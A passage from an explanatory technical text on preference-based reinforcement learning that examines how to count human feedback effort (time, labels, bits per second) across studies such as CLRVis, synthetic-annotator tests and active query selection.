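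where $f(t)$ is 1/3.8 between 0.2 and 4 seconds and zero elsewhere. A situation that began 1.5 seconds before the rating and ended 1 second before it gets a weight of 0.5/3.8, or about 0.13. One that ended more than 4 seconds earlier gets none.

One rating covers several steps, and some steps receive no rating. The number of ratings is a poor measure of effort here, because a trainer who gives 50 ratings in 15 minutes has spent as long watching as one who gives 200. Human time is the total time the trainer spends watching, including stretches without feedback.

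When a trainer gives feedback live, environment steps, elapsed time and human time all rise together during training. A faster simulator doesn't help, because the trainer still has to follow the game. Warnell and colleagues' agent needed only a few thousand steps of interaction, whereas they put the figure for Christiano and colleagues' method at around 10 million, most of which nobody has to watch. Fifteen minutes would be enough for 180 to 300 comparisons at 3 to 5 seconds each, but that counts only the time spent on queries, whereas live training time includes the whole session.

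The 15 minutes also leaves out some machine preparation. Before the trainer arrived, the software had used random play to train part of the network to compress the game's images. Leaving this out is reasonable when the curve is plotted against human time, but a plot against elapsed time would have to include it.

### Giving a synthetic annotator a time cost

A synthetic annotator answers almost instantly, so researchers have to assume how long a human would take, usually a fixed number of seconds per answer. Zhang and colleagues assume 3 seconds for each comparison, the lower end of the range that Christiano and colleagues measured.

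If researchers assume the same time per label for two methods, plotting against labelling time instead of the number of labels adds no information. The time axis is the label axis multiplied by a constant, so the ranking cannot change. The assumed time per label can affect the ranking only when it differs between methods, and the result then depends on how well the researchers estimated the difference.

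Using a fixed time per answer also assumes that the thousandth answer takes as long as the first. Annotators may speed up with practice or slow down as they tire, and the clips change as the policy improves. Researchers could test the assumption with little effort by timing a few people on queries from the beginning, middle and end of training. They could then redraw the curve with the shortest and longest plausible times to see whether the ranking holds.

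### How far synthetic answers resemble human ones

Counting the right amount of human time for each synthetic label would not make the labels realistic. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this on a simulated two-legged walker that had to learn to stand, walk or run. For each task, they trained one policy on labels from a crowd, one on labels from a synthetic annotator and one on the true reward.

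Training lasted 500,000 environment steps. The researchers collected feedback in ten rounds, one every 20,000 steps from step 10,000 to step 190,000. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded pairs for which the majority answer was "cannot tell" and trained the reward model on 100 of the rest. The synthetic annotator always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

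The next table gives the policies' average returns as a fraction of the return from training on the true reward.

| Environment steps | Source of labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 190,000 | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

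The source of the labels made almost no difference until the last round of feedback. After that, policies trained on synthetic labels did better on every task than those trained on human labels, and by a wide margin on the standing task. Testing a method only with synthetic labels would have overestimated its final performance with human labels.

In a separate test of the first round, policies trained with human labels scored higher than those trained with synthetic labels, with 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. People and the synthetic annotator judged the same pairs, and each policy then trained for 20,000 steps. They agreed on only 58% to 75% of the pairs. People often declared a tie between two aimless clips, while the synthetic annotator never did. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties helped, which fits B-Pref's finding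 that, at least on the four-legged task, an annotator allowed to declare ties was more useful than one that always chose.

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the later gap arises because people find it harder to guide a policy once its behaviour resembles the target. That may be right, but agreement between annotators rose during training. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that choosing may have become easier. The scoring also favours the synthetic annotator, because its labels came from the same formula that measures performance. If the crowd agreed on a style of standing that the formula does not reward, a policy that learned that style would score lower.

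Each policy trained on 1,000 human labels, which would take one person 50 to 83 minutes at 3 to 5 seconds each. But 50 people answered each pair, so those labels required 50,000 answers, or 42 to 69 hours at the same rate, excluding pairs that the reward model did not use. Metcalf and colleagues plotted their curves against environment steps and paid participants per pair according to the expected completion time, so the actual time cannot be worked out from either the curves or the pay. The results also do not show how a policy would perform with labels from one person, which most estimates of human time assume.

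## An experiment scored by human time: ranking clusters against comparing pairs

Zhang and colleagues regard labelling as the bottleneck, so they plot performance against human time. They also designed a method to use less of that time, CLRVis, which they presented in 2022 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A person using CLRVis ranks whole groups of situations at once instead of comparing situations two at a time. The tasks are simple, but the paper reports results in seconds of human time, plots performance against environment steps, and gives computing times, so a reader can check the argument about human time against the experiment.

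### From a map to labels

CLRVis works with states rather than clips. A state is the condition of the simulated robot at one moment, which a person can view as a still image. In each round of feedback, the software draws 2,000 states as points on a two-dimensional map. It places them with t-SNE, which reduces long lists of numbers to two dimensions and is designed to keep similar items close together. The person circles groups of similar states and ranks the groups from best to worst.

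The software then turns the ranking into ordinary comparisons. If group A ranks above group B, every state in A counts as preferred to every state in B, so groups of $m$ and $n$ states give $m \times n$ labels.

This works well only if the states in a group are about equally good. A good state in a low-ranked group is ranked below every state in the groups above it, even the ones it is better than. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this part of the method while building a successor to CLRVis. Over ten sets of robot behaviour, true reward varied more within groups that an algorithm found on a t-SNE map than within groups from hierarchical clustering, which merges similar items step by step into a tree. A person might circle better groups than the algorithm did, but would start from the same map.

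### What 25,000 labels are worth

Suppose the person circles five groups of 50 states each. Five groups make 10 pairs, and each pair gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 labels, so a single ranking produces 25,000 labels. A person answering them one by one, at 3 seconds each, would need almost 21 hours.

The order of the groups contains far less information than that suggests. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit when both answers are equally likely. Five groups can be put in $5! = 120$ orders, so choosing one gives at most $\log_2 120 \approx 6.9$ bits, about the same as seven such answers.

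The grouping also carries information. There are about $2^{558}$ ways to divide 250 states into five groups of 50, so the grouping and order together can carry at most about 565 bits, still only 2% of what 25,000 independent answers could carry. Much of the grouping comes from the map, because the software has already placed similar states side by side and the person mainly decides where to draw the lines.

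Most of the 25,000 labels follow from the others. Once the person has ranked A above B, B above C, C above D and D above E, the order of the other six pairs of groups is settled, and those six pairs supply 15,000 of the labels. If the person swaps two neighbouring groups, 2,500 labels are wrong in the same way, whereas if 2,500 separate answers were wrong at random, the correct answers about similar states would mostly outweigh them.

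The loss function adds up the labels, so it counts one answer copied 2,500 times as 2,500 independent answers. Suppose a person orders two groups, A and B, correctly nine times out of ten. Starting from even odds, one answer favouring A makes the odds 9 to 1 that A is better. If 2,500 independent answers of the same quality all favoured A, the odds would be $9^{2500}$ to 1.

The copies are still useful, even though the label count doesn't measure the amount of human judgement. One comparison gives the reward model two states to learn from, while the ranking gives it 250, with a rough idea of how good each one is.

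OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem with text in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labellers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, giving 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by keeping the comparisons from each ranking together in training and dividing their loss by the number of pairs, which made predictions on new data much more accurate.

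Kompatscher and colleagues tried training on all $m \times n$ pairs, as CLRVis does, and found that the policies often got stuck in local optima (mediocre behaviour that no small change improves). They therefore draw only as many pairs as the larger group has members, so two groups of 50 give 50 labels instead of 2,500. They give no figures for this comparison, but one of their simulations also suggests that derived labels are less useful than direct ones. The simulation covered six tasks with five runs each, and a synthetic annotator compared either two single behaviours or two groups chosen by the software.

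With 400 comparisons, the group method produced 1,209 labels on average, compared with 400 for single pairs. Its final scores were 41% higher, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). When the researchers limited both methods to the same number of labels, the group method did worse, with an average normalised score of about 0 against 0.58 for single pairs (p = 0.04).

### When splitting a ranking is safe

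Rank-breaking is the statisticians' term for splitting rankings into pairs. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) shows that when people rank every item they see, simple rank-breaking performs about as well as a method built for whole rankings. But Khetan and Oh (2016) explain in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that treating the pairs from a partial ranking as independent can leave an error that no amount of further data removes. A ranking of groups is partial because it doesn't order the states inside each group.

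The error arises because the missing pairs are not random. Suppose state A would beat state B in two direct comparisons out of three, and a person sorts a large set of states into a better half and a worse half. If B lands in the better half 50% of the time, then under the ranking version of the Bradley-Terry model, A lands there 75% of the time. The pair produces a label only when they land in different halves. The label favors A with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and B with probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A therefore wins three-quarters of the labels instead of two-thirds, and the reward model overestimates the gap between them.

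How much the gap between two states is exaggerated depends on where they lie relative to the dividing line, so rescaling the rewards before the policy trains on them would not correct it. However, the theory gives every item its own score, whereas a reward model applies what it learns about one state to similar ones. The theory is therefore a reason to be wary of CLRVis's labels, but it doesn't establish that the learned reward was wrong in these experiments.

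### How Zhang and colleagues counted the seconds

Zhang and colleagues compared CLRVis with the ordinary method of comparing one pair of states at a time. They tested it on three simulated robots: Reacher (a jointed arm), Cheetah (a two-legged runner) and Swimmer (a chain of links moving through fluid). They used five seeds, which set the random choices in a run, to show how much the results depended on chance.

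Synthetic annotators provided most of the labels, but a real person provided them for three seeds on two of the tasks. Kompatscher and colleagues overlook these runs when they describe the evaluation of CLRVis as purely synthetic, though there is little evidence from people.

Most of the human time in the results is therefore an estimate. Zhang and colleagues assumed that each pairwise comparison takes 3 seconds. For cluster ranking, they timed a person for a few rounds and used the average. That average is less well founded than the 3 seconds, because so few rounds can't show whether people speed up with practice or slow down when the agent's behaviour becomes harder to judge.

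In one of the two experimental set-ups, both methods received the same amount of human time at each iteration. If a round of cluster ranking took 90 seconds, for example, the baseline would receive 30 comparisons. As long as the agents also take the same number of environment steps per iteration, the results can be plotted against iterations, steps or human time without changing the comparison, because all three grow in proportion for both methods. Any gap in performance then comes from how informative the two kinds of query are per second of human time.

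Forcing both methods onto one schedule can be unfair, though, because one may work best with frequent, brief feedback and the other with occasional long sessions. In the other set-up, each method followed its own schedule. This is closer to how a laboratory would use them, but the axes no longer match.

The plots also leave out the human time needed to find a good schedule. Trying several numbers of comparisons per iteration takes no human time when a program answers the queries, but otherwise a person would have to label every trial run.

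### The results in seconds

CLRVis needed much less human time on two of the three tasks and had no advantage on Swimmer. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the reported times and a rate of 3 seconds per comparison.

| | Reacher | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Human time with CLRVis | 1,330 seconds (22 minutes) | 1,800 seconds (30 minutes) |
| Human time with pairwise comparisons | 3,345 seconds (56 minutes) | 12,489 seconds (3 hours 28 minutes) |
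| Comparisons that the baseline used | 1,115 | 4,163 |
| Baseline time divided by CLRVis time | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Time per comparison at which the methods would tie | 1.2 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

These advantages are too large to come from the choice of 3 seconds per comparison. Comparing single states could take slightly less, since a still image has no playing time. But to match CLRVis's time on Reacher, a person would have to look at two images, decide and press a button in 1.2 seconds, for more than 1,100 comparisons. At 5 seconds per comparison, CLRVis would be about 4 times as fast on Reacher and 12 times as fast on Cheetah.

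CLRVis would also keep its lead if Zhang and colleagues had greatly underestimated the time that cluster ranking takes. On Reacher, it would lose the lead only if the rounds took 2.5 times as long as the average they used, and on Cheetah only if the rounds took almost 7 times as long.

Cluster ranking helped on two of the three tasks, and its advantage ranged from none to sevenfold. Three tasks are too few to show how often it helps, and they give little basis for predicting the result on a fourth.

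### The same experiment in steps and machine hours

In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues also plot performance against environment steps. CLRVis may need more steps than the baseline, pairwise comparison, so someone who saw only that plot might well choose pairwise comparison.

Whether this matters depends on how much computation a step takes, and Zhang and colleagues call the computation negligible. They report total computing times of about 6 hours for one set of experiments and about 60 hours for another. If the 60-hour set covered three tasks, two methods and five seeds, it contained 30 runs of about 2 hours each.

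Assuming roughly 2 hours, we can estimate the cost of one Cheetah run from the earlier prices of \$7.25 per hour of labelling and \$1 per hour of machine time.

| One Cheetah run | Labelling | Computing | Computing as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | \$25.15 | \$2 | 7% |
| CLRVis | \$3.63 | \$2 | 36% |

It is fair to call computing time "negligible" for the baseline, but less fair for CLRVis, which removes most of the labelling and leaves the computing time unchanged. Ignoring computing time is harder to justify for methods that save more human time.

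Even so, the extra steps would not cancel the saving in a simulator. CLRVis saves about \$4 of labelling on Reacher, enough to pay for 4 more machine hours. Under these assumptions, a run could take three times as many steps before the saving was gone, and on Cheetah almost 12 times as many. On a physical arm running at 20 steps a second, however, 100,000 extra steps would take 83 minutes, more than the 34 minutes of labelling that CLRVis saves on Reacher.

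Computing was not negligible even here when measured in hours instead of dollars. A 2-hour run takes four times as long as the 30 minutes of labelling on Cheetah. In the experiments the researchers ran, computing probably outweighed human labelling, the reverse of the balance they describe, because synthetic annotators gave most of the labels without using human time, while the machines did run for the 6 and 60 hours.

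### How strong the baseline was

CLRVis's large advantage means more because the baseline was stronger here than it would be in practice. The experiment counted only 3 seconds per comparison, close to the least a person would need, and the baseline's synthetic annotator never gave a wrong answer. In a later experiment by Kompatscher and colleagues, users who worked with reinforcement learning every day answered 12.8% of pairwise comparisons wrongly, so the baseline would probably have needed more labels if they had come from humans. CLRVis gets some wrong labels even in simulation, because a perfect ranking of groups still produces them wherever the groups overlap.

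The baseline compared single states, but Christiano and colleagues had already found that the reward model learns less per second of human time from comparisons of still images than from comparisons of clips. CLRVis therefore beat a weaker form of pairwise comparison than the one most researchers use. To match CLRVis, clips would have had to be 2.5 times as efficient as single states on Reacher and almost 7 times as efficient on Cheetah. That may be possible, at least on Reacher.

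Clips may have been less useful on these tasks, however. According to Kompatscher and colleagues, the tasks used simplified reward functions and the goals were static poses, so one image shows everything a person needs to know. This also makes the tasks unusually well suited to a map of states. With a backflip, by contrast, a still image of Hopper upside down could come from a good flip or a bad fall, and a person who circled 50 such images would be grouping successes with failures.

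### A later test with ten people

Kompatscher and colleagues designed their successor for movements, so the person compares groups of clips instead of groups of states. The person selects the groups from a circular chart in which similar clips share a branch. Ten users with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning each taught Hopper to move to the right, once by comparing groups and once by comparing pairs. They gave feedback for seven 3-minute rounds with each tool, so human time was equal by design.

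Users gave 86.7% more labels on average with the group tool than when comparing pairs, and 10.8% of the labels were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The trained policies scored 1,043 on average with groups and 648 with pairs, and the group tool produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. Kompatscher and colleagues state that the sample is too small for statistical significance. The result, from an experiment in which real people did all the labelling, is in the same direction as the one for CLRVis but much smaller.

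Each answer about two groups produces several labels, so the extra labels again overstate the extra judgement. The time per label also fell only modestly. In three demonstrations with the same interface, the researchers collected 601 labels in 35 minutes, 616 in 40 minutes and 1,032 in 34 minutes, or 3.5, 3.9 and 2.0 seconds per label, including the time spent exploring the chart. Two of those figures are within the range that contractors needed for ordinary comparisons of clips. If the group tool helps, a good part of the benefit may come from letting people choose what to compare. In the simulation with equal numbers of labels, groups picked by an annotator who could survey all the behaviours led to much better policies than groups picked by the software. However, that annotator chose by looking up the true rewards, which no person can do, so the simulation probably overstates the benefit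 of letting people choose.

The users also found the group tool harder work. One, whose best policy came from it, called it "more cognitively demanding" than comparing pairs, and another said it took several rounds to get used to. Neither study tested sessions longer than 21 minutes, in which fatigue could reduce some of the tool's speed.

Learning the interface also takes time. Each participant had 30 minutes of training on the two tools before giving any feedback that counted. If CLRVis needed 30 minutes of instruction and comparing pairs needed none, its total on Reacher would rise from 1,330 to 3,130 seconds, compared with 3,345 for the baseline. On Cheetah it would rise to 3,600 seconds, still less than a third of the baseline's 12,489. A person who labelled several tasks would need the training only once.

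## How much an answer tells per second

A label count overstates what a person contributes when one cluster ranking produces thousands of labels. A count of seconds has a different fault, since it treats a minute of careless clicking as equal to a minute of careful comparison. The information rate corrects for both:

$$R = \frac{I}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time}]}$$

Here $I$ is the expected information from a query, in bits, and $\mathbb{E}[\text{time}]$ is the average time a person needs to answer it. A query that yields 0.6 bits in 4 seconds and one that yields 1.8 bits in 12 seconds both have a rate of 0.15 bits per second.

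### What a yes-or-no answer is worth

One bit per yes-or-no answer, the figure used earlier for cluster rankings, is the maximum. If one of the two answers has probability $p$ beforehand, the average information is the entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a two-way answer falls as the answer becomes easier to predict. It is 0.84 bits when the more likely answer has a probability of 73% (as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example), 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%.

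Careless answers are hard to predict too, but they say nothing about what the person wants, so their share has to come off:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{preference})$$

The second term is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain for someone who already knew the person's preference. If the person always presses the intended button, it is zero. If they press the wrong one 10% of the time, it is 0.47 bits, and an evenly balanced comparison yields only 0.53 bits. Almost half the information is lost because the software has no way to identify which answers are wrong. Someone who answers at random gives no information.

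An answer carries less information when the reward model can already predict the person's preference, and less still when the person makes errors. If the model is 90% confident in its prediction and the person errs 10% of the time, the answer yields 0.21 bits.

A choice between two answers gives at most one bit. Adding a third button for ties raises the maximum to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, but answers reach it only if people press all three buttons equally often.

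### A few hundred bits an hour

Ibarz and colleagues call preferences an inefficient way to get information from people, "providing only a few hundred bits per hour per human". A person who takes 3 to 5 seconds per comparison makes 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour. Each comparison gives at most one bit, so the ceiling is 720 to 1,200 bits an hour. Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 comparisons an hour, and they observed mistakes in 5% to 10% of their annotators' answers.

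| Comparison | Bits each | Bits per hour at 750 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced, no mistakes | 1 | 750 |
| Evenly balanced, 5% mistakes | 0.71 | 535 |
| Evenly balanced, 10% mistakes | 0.53 | 398 |
| Preference 90% predictable, 5% mistakes | 0.30 | 223 |

So the statement holds up, and the last row suggests that the rate drops as the reward model improves, unless the software finds new questions that it cannot yet answer. (The assumption by Christiano and colleagues that 10% of answers are random corresponds to 5% mistakes, since a random answer is right half the time.)

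On these figures, the full schedule of 6,800 labels yields at most about 4,850 bits if 5% of them are wrong. That is about 600 bytes, the size of a short paragraph of plain text. This is enough to learn to play Pong only because the network generalises from these labels to millions of steps.

The information rate measures how fast the reward model learns about the reward, but not all of that information helps the policy improve. A comparison of two clips can provide a lot of information about situations that the policy will never enter again.

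### How long a clip should be

Clip length affects both how much an answer tells and how long it takes to give. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. The person spends time on the whole comparison, so the number of frames matters little to them. In early experiments, shortening clips to less than one or two seconds did not significantly reduce the time each comparison took.

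Christiano and colleagues judged clips below a certain length less efficient per second of human time, probably because part of the labelling time is not spent watching. The person still has to work out what is going on in each clip, decide, and press a button. Shortening an already short clip therefore reduces the information in the answer but barely reduces the time needed to give it.

Very long clips also waste labelling time, because a choice between two videos gives at most one bit of information, however long the videos are. Some earlier methods had people compare entire runs of behaviour, which Christiano and colleagues estimate would take about ten times as much human time per comparison as short clips. Comparing whole runs can therefore give as much information per second only if a comparison of short clips gives no more than about a tenth of a bit.

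In some tasks, nothing notable happens within a second or two, so nearly all comparisons of short clips are ties. In the Atari games, people often found longer clips easier to compare because they gave more context, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Q*bert confused their annotators. One to two seconds suited most of their tasks, but clip length is a setting to test again for each new task.

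### Labels, selections and rankings of words

A comparison is a small query, and a bigger one can yield more information per second if people can answer it fast enough. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both the information in an answer and the time it takes. Their system learns a classifier rather than a reward, sorting words into positive ones such as "healthy" and negative ones such as "scary". An embedding turns each word into a list of 300 numbers, with similar words close together, and the classifier is a flat boundary through that space. They model a person's choice among several words with the many-option version of Bradley-Terry, so the problem is closely related to reward learning, though words are much quicker to take in than clips.

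The comparison covers three types of query. For a single label, the person marks one word as positive or negative. For a selection, the person sees a set of words, picks the most positive (or the most negative) and labels it. For a ranking, the person puts the whole set in order and marks where the positive words end. With $n$ words, a selection has $2n$ possible answers. A ranking has $n!$ possible orders and $n+1$ places for the mark, so it has $(n+1)!$ possible answers.

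The accuracy figures come from a synthetic annotator that drew a score for each word from a normal distribution, with the mean and spread taken from an existing dataset of word sentiment. The times come from crowdworkers who ranked and selected from sets of two to eight words. After attention checks, 83 people remained for selections and 63 for rankings. Straight lines fitted the average times well:

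$$t_{\text{selection}} = 4.01 + 0.63n \qquad t_{\text{ranking}} = -0.32 + 4.41n$$

An extra word thus adds about 0.6 seconds to a selection and 4.4 seconds to a ranking. The next table shows how many answers were needed to classify 75% of test words correctly, using sets of four words that the software chose to be informative. Each total time is the product of the two columns before it.

| Query | Possible answers | Most bits per answer | Answers needed | Seconds per answer | Total time |
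|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single label | 2 | 1 | 1,310 | 4.37 | 95 minutes |
| Selection | 8 | 3 | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Ranking | 120 | 6.9 | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs the fewest answers, 85% fewer than single labels, but selection takes the least human time. A researcher's choice between them therefore depends on whether they plot accuracy against the number of answers or against human time.

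The gap between 51 and 55 minutes is small, though, and would disappear if a ranking took 16 seconds instead of 17.3. Individual times also varied widely around the fitted lines, and the number of words explained only 11% of the variation for selections and 37% for rankings.

There is more reason to doubt the 95 minutes, which assumes 4.37 seconds per label. That figure is probably an extrapolation, since all the timed queries had at least two words, and extending both fitted lines to a single word and taking the mean gives exactly 4.37 seconds. It is quite possibly too high, because a selection involves two actions and a label only one. At 2.3 seconds per label, 1,310 labels would take no longer than the selections, and 2.3 seconds seems a plausible time for deciding that "scary" is negative. The case for selections and rankings over plain labels therefore depends on the time per label,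 which a short test could measure.

### Why the predicted rate favours rankings

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also estimate the information rate directly. They predict a higher rate for rankings than for selections at every set size, including four, which seems to contradict the table.

A four-word ranking takes about 2.65 times as long as a selection, so it must provide more than 2.65 times as much information to have the higher rate. In the simulated learning, one ranking provided as much information as about 2.45 selections (468/191), which slightly favours selections. The predicted ratio was only slightly higher, but it was above 2.65 and so favoured rankings.

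The predicted rate is also in bits of information about the classifier, while the table gives the number of answers needed to reach a particular accuracy. Information about a part of the space with few test words adds bits but hardly changes the accuracy. The prediction also assumes that people answer according to the choice formula, whereas the synthetic annotator's scores came from a dataset.

The high estimate for rankings is not unreasonable in itself. A ranking of four words contains three successive choices and four labels, against one choice and one label in a selection. When answers are noisy, each of these parts adds information that the others do not already supply. (The paper's table gives a four-word ranking about 4.3 bits at most, but its own formula, $\log_2 5!$, gives 6.9.)

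The predicted rate for rankings keeps rising up to ten words, the largest set considered, and ten-word rankings are predicted to be the best choice overall. They probably also produced the headline result, a saving of more than 57% of the time that single labels take. The abstract doesn't give the configuration behind that result, but it cannot be the four-word sets, which save about 47% with selections and 42% with rankings.

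A rough calculation supports this reading. By the fitted line, a ten-word ranking takes 43.8 seconds, so a 57% saving would mean about 56 rankings to reach the target. For four words, the number of answers fell almost exactly in proportion to the maximum bits per answer. A ten-word ranking can carry at most 25.25 bits, so the same proportion would give 52 rankings. However, nobody was timed on more than eight words, and the saving depends on the doubtful figure of 4.37 seconds per label.

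For selections, larger sets stop helping at a much smaller size. Choosing from ten words reduces the error more per answer than choosing from three, but less per second, and the predicted rate per second peaks at three words. With a different set of response times, the predicted best query overall became a selection from two words. The best query therefore depends on the interface as much as on the task. Clips would change the trade-off again, because a person has to watch four clips before ranking them but can read four words almost at a glance.

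### Choosing which question to ask

The software can also get more information from each answer by choosing what to ask about, which researchers call active query selection. In the word experiments, reaching 75% accuracy with single labels took more than 2,000 answers when words were picked at random and about 1,300 when the software selected them. For rankings of four words, active selection reduced the number from 315 to just under 200.

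The questions whose answers a reward model predicts with the least confidence may also be the hardest for a person to answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a robot whose owner has an ideal speed for it between 0 and 10 metres per second. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 would halve the possibilities by showing whether the ideal is below or above 5, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 would settle the same point and be much easier.

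Volume removal is the rule that leads to such questions. It looks for the query that is expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards. For two options, it maximises $1 - \bar p_1^2 - \bar p_2^2$, where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over the candidates. Bıyık and colleagues show that two identical options reach the maximum. They propose maximising information gain, the $I$ above, instead. A case with two equally likely candidate rewards, X and Y, shows the difference.

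| | Hard question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the first answer if X is right | 50% | 99% |
| Chance of the first answer if Y is right | 50% | 1% |
| Volume-removal score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Software's uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Person's own uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

Volume removal gives the easy and hard questions the same score, even though the person can only guess at the hard one, so their answer provides no information. Information gain subtracts the person's uncertainty about their answer, and therefore gives the easy question a higher score.

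In simulations, information gain led to faster learning than volume removal, and people who tried both found information gain's questions easier. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), found a lower proportion of wrong answers with information gain, with the largest reduction among the early questions. Participants answered 15 questions of each kind, so the comparison controls for the number of answers but not the time spent. If easier questions are also quicker to answer, it understates the advantage of information gain.

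### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also give each query a cost $c$, such as the time it takes, and choose the query with the largest $I - c$. The software should stop asking once this difference is negative for every available query.

Subtracting a penalty for labelling time from the information gained can favour a different query than dividing the information by the time. Suppose a quick query yields 0.5 bits in 3 seconds and a slow one yields 0.9 bits in 9 seconds. The quick query has the higher information rate, 0.17 bits per second against 0.10. But with a penalty of 0.05 bits per second, the slow query has a net value of 0.45 bits and the quick one only 0.35. At 0.15 bits per second, the quick query is the better choice, and at 0.2 neither is worth asking. The information rate can guide how to use a fixed amount of labelling time, but deciding when to stop requires putting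 a value on that time.

### Disagreement between reward models

Calculating information gain exactly is impractical for neural networks, so Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among their three reward models as a proxy. If all three models predict even odds for a pair, they agree, so the rule skips it. This makes the rule more like information gain than volume removal.

The rule did not work reliably, as the mixed results described earlier show. A likely cause is that three models give a poor estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Annotators' difficulty with hard pairs doesn't explain the failures, because the tests in which the rule did harm used synthetic labels, and a program can always tell two clips apart. Ideally, Christiano and colleagues would have chosen queries by the expected value of the information each would provide. Ibarz and colleagues add that the extra models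 slowed the reward model's updates, so the rule also used machine time.

Models can make confident but conflicting predictions about a pair because of details that a person can hardly see, as in Hejna and Sadigh's experiments, where many of the chosen pairs looked identical. The choice formula treats a comparison as hard only when the rewards are close, so it doesn't account for large differences that are difficult to spot.

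Active selection does not have to make queries slower to answer. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed people on word sets that their software had chosen early, midway and late in learning. After accounting for set size, they found no difference in response time (p = 0.90). Their selection rule, like that of Bıyık and colleagues, avoids questions that people would be unsure how to answer, such as whether "table" is a positive word. But the test didn't include randomly chosen sets, so it cannot rule out that all the selected sets took longer than random ones would have.

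### A guarantee that counts answers

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove a limit on how many queries active selection needs. Their agent first explores without any reward. The software then picks a small set of situations and asks a person whether the action in each was good or bad. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of queries grows no faster than

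$$\frac{H \, d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $d$ measures how complicated the person's pattern of answers can be, and $\Delta$ describes how clear the questions are. For every possible question, the probability that the person says "good" must differ from one half by more than $\Delta$. Someone who is always right at least 80% of the time has a $\Delta$ of about 0.3.

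The limit does not depend on how close to perfect the policy has to be or how complicated the environment is. This helps explain why agents can take millions of steps but need only hundreds or thousands of labels.

The guarantee limits the number of answers, though, not the time they take, and it assumes there are no near-ties, which take people longest to answer. A near-tie has a probability close to one half, and a single one among the possible questions makes $\Delta$ tiny. If people answer the least clear question correctly 55% of the time instead of 80%, the limit rises by a factor of 36.

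In Kong and Yang's simulation, active selection needed about 70 queries to reach a given accuracy, and random selection needed about 200. Active selection would save human time if each query took less than 2.9 times as long to answer as a random one. If a random query takes 3 seconds, an actively selected one could take up to 8.6 seconds, which is a comfortable margin. The margin shrinks quickly when a method saves fewer queries. A method that saves 20% of the queries loses the whole benefit if each takes 25% longer to answer.

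Kong and Yang cite Ibarz and colleagues' paper among those in which active selection beat random selection, but Ibarz and colleagues found no such gain.

### Response time as evidence

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses how long people take to choose, as well as what they choose, to learn their preferences. People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they don't, so response time can show how strong the preference is, which the choice alone does not record. The interface can measure response time without asking the person to do anything more.

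The method uses a drift-diffusion model from psychology. Imagine a running tally of evidence that starts at zero. It drifts towards the better option at a speed $u$, the difference in value between the two options, and random noise pushes it up and down on the way. The person chooses as soon as the tally reaches $+a$ or $-a$. A cautious person has a larger $a$, and so takes longer and makes fewer mistakes. The model gives

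$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2au}} \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

The left-hand formula is Bradley-Terry again. The next table sets $a$ to 1 and measures time in arbitrary units.

| Difference in value, $u$ | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

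The last two rows are hard to distinguish from the choices alone, because the person picks the better option almost every time in both, but the decision time falls by half between them. Weak preferences are easier to distinguish by the choices, which vary a good deal, than by the decision times, which barely change.

The method scores each choice as $+1$ or $-1$ and divides the average choice by the average decision time. In the model, this ratio equals $u/a$. If a person chooses the $+1$ option all ten times, an average time of 0.5 gives a ratio of 2, and an average time of 0.25 gives a ratio of 4. A linear regression over many queries then estimates how much the person values each feature of the options.

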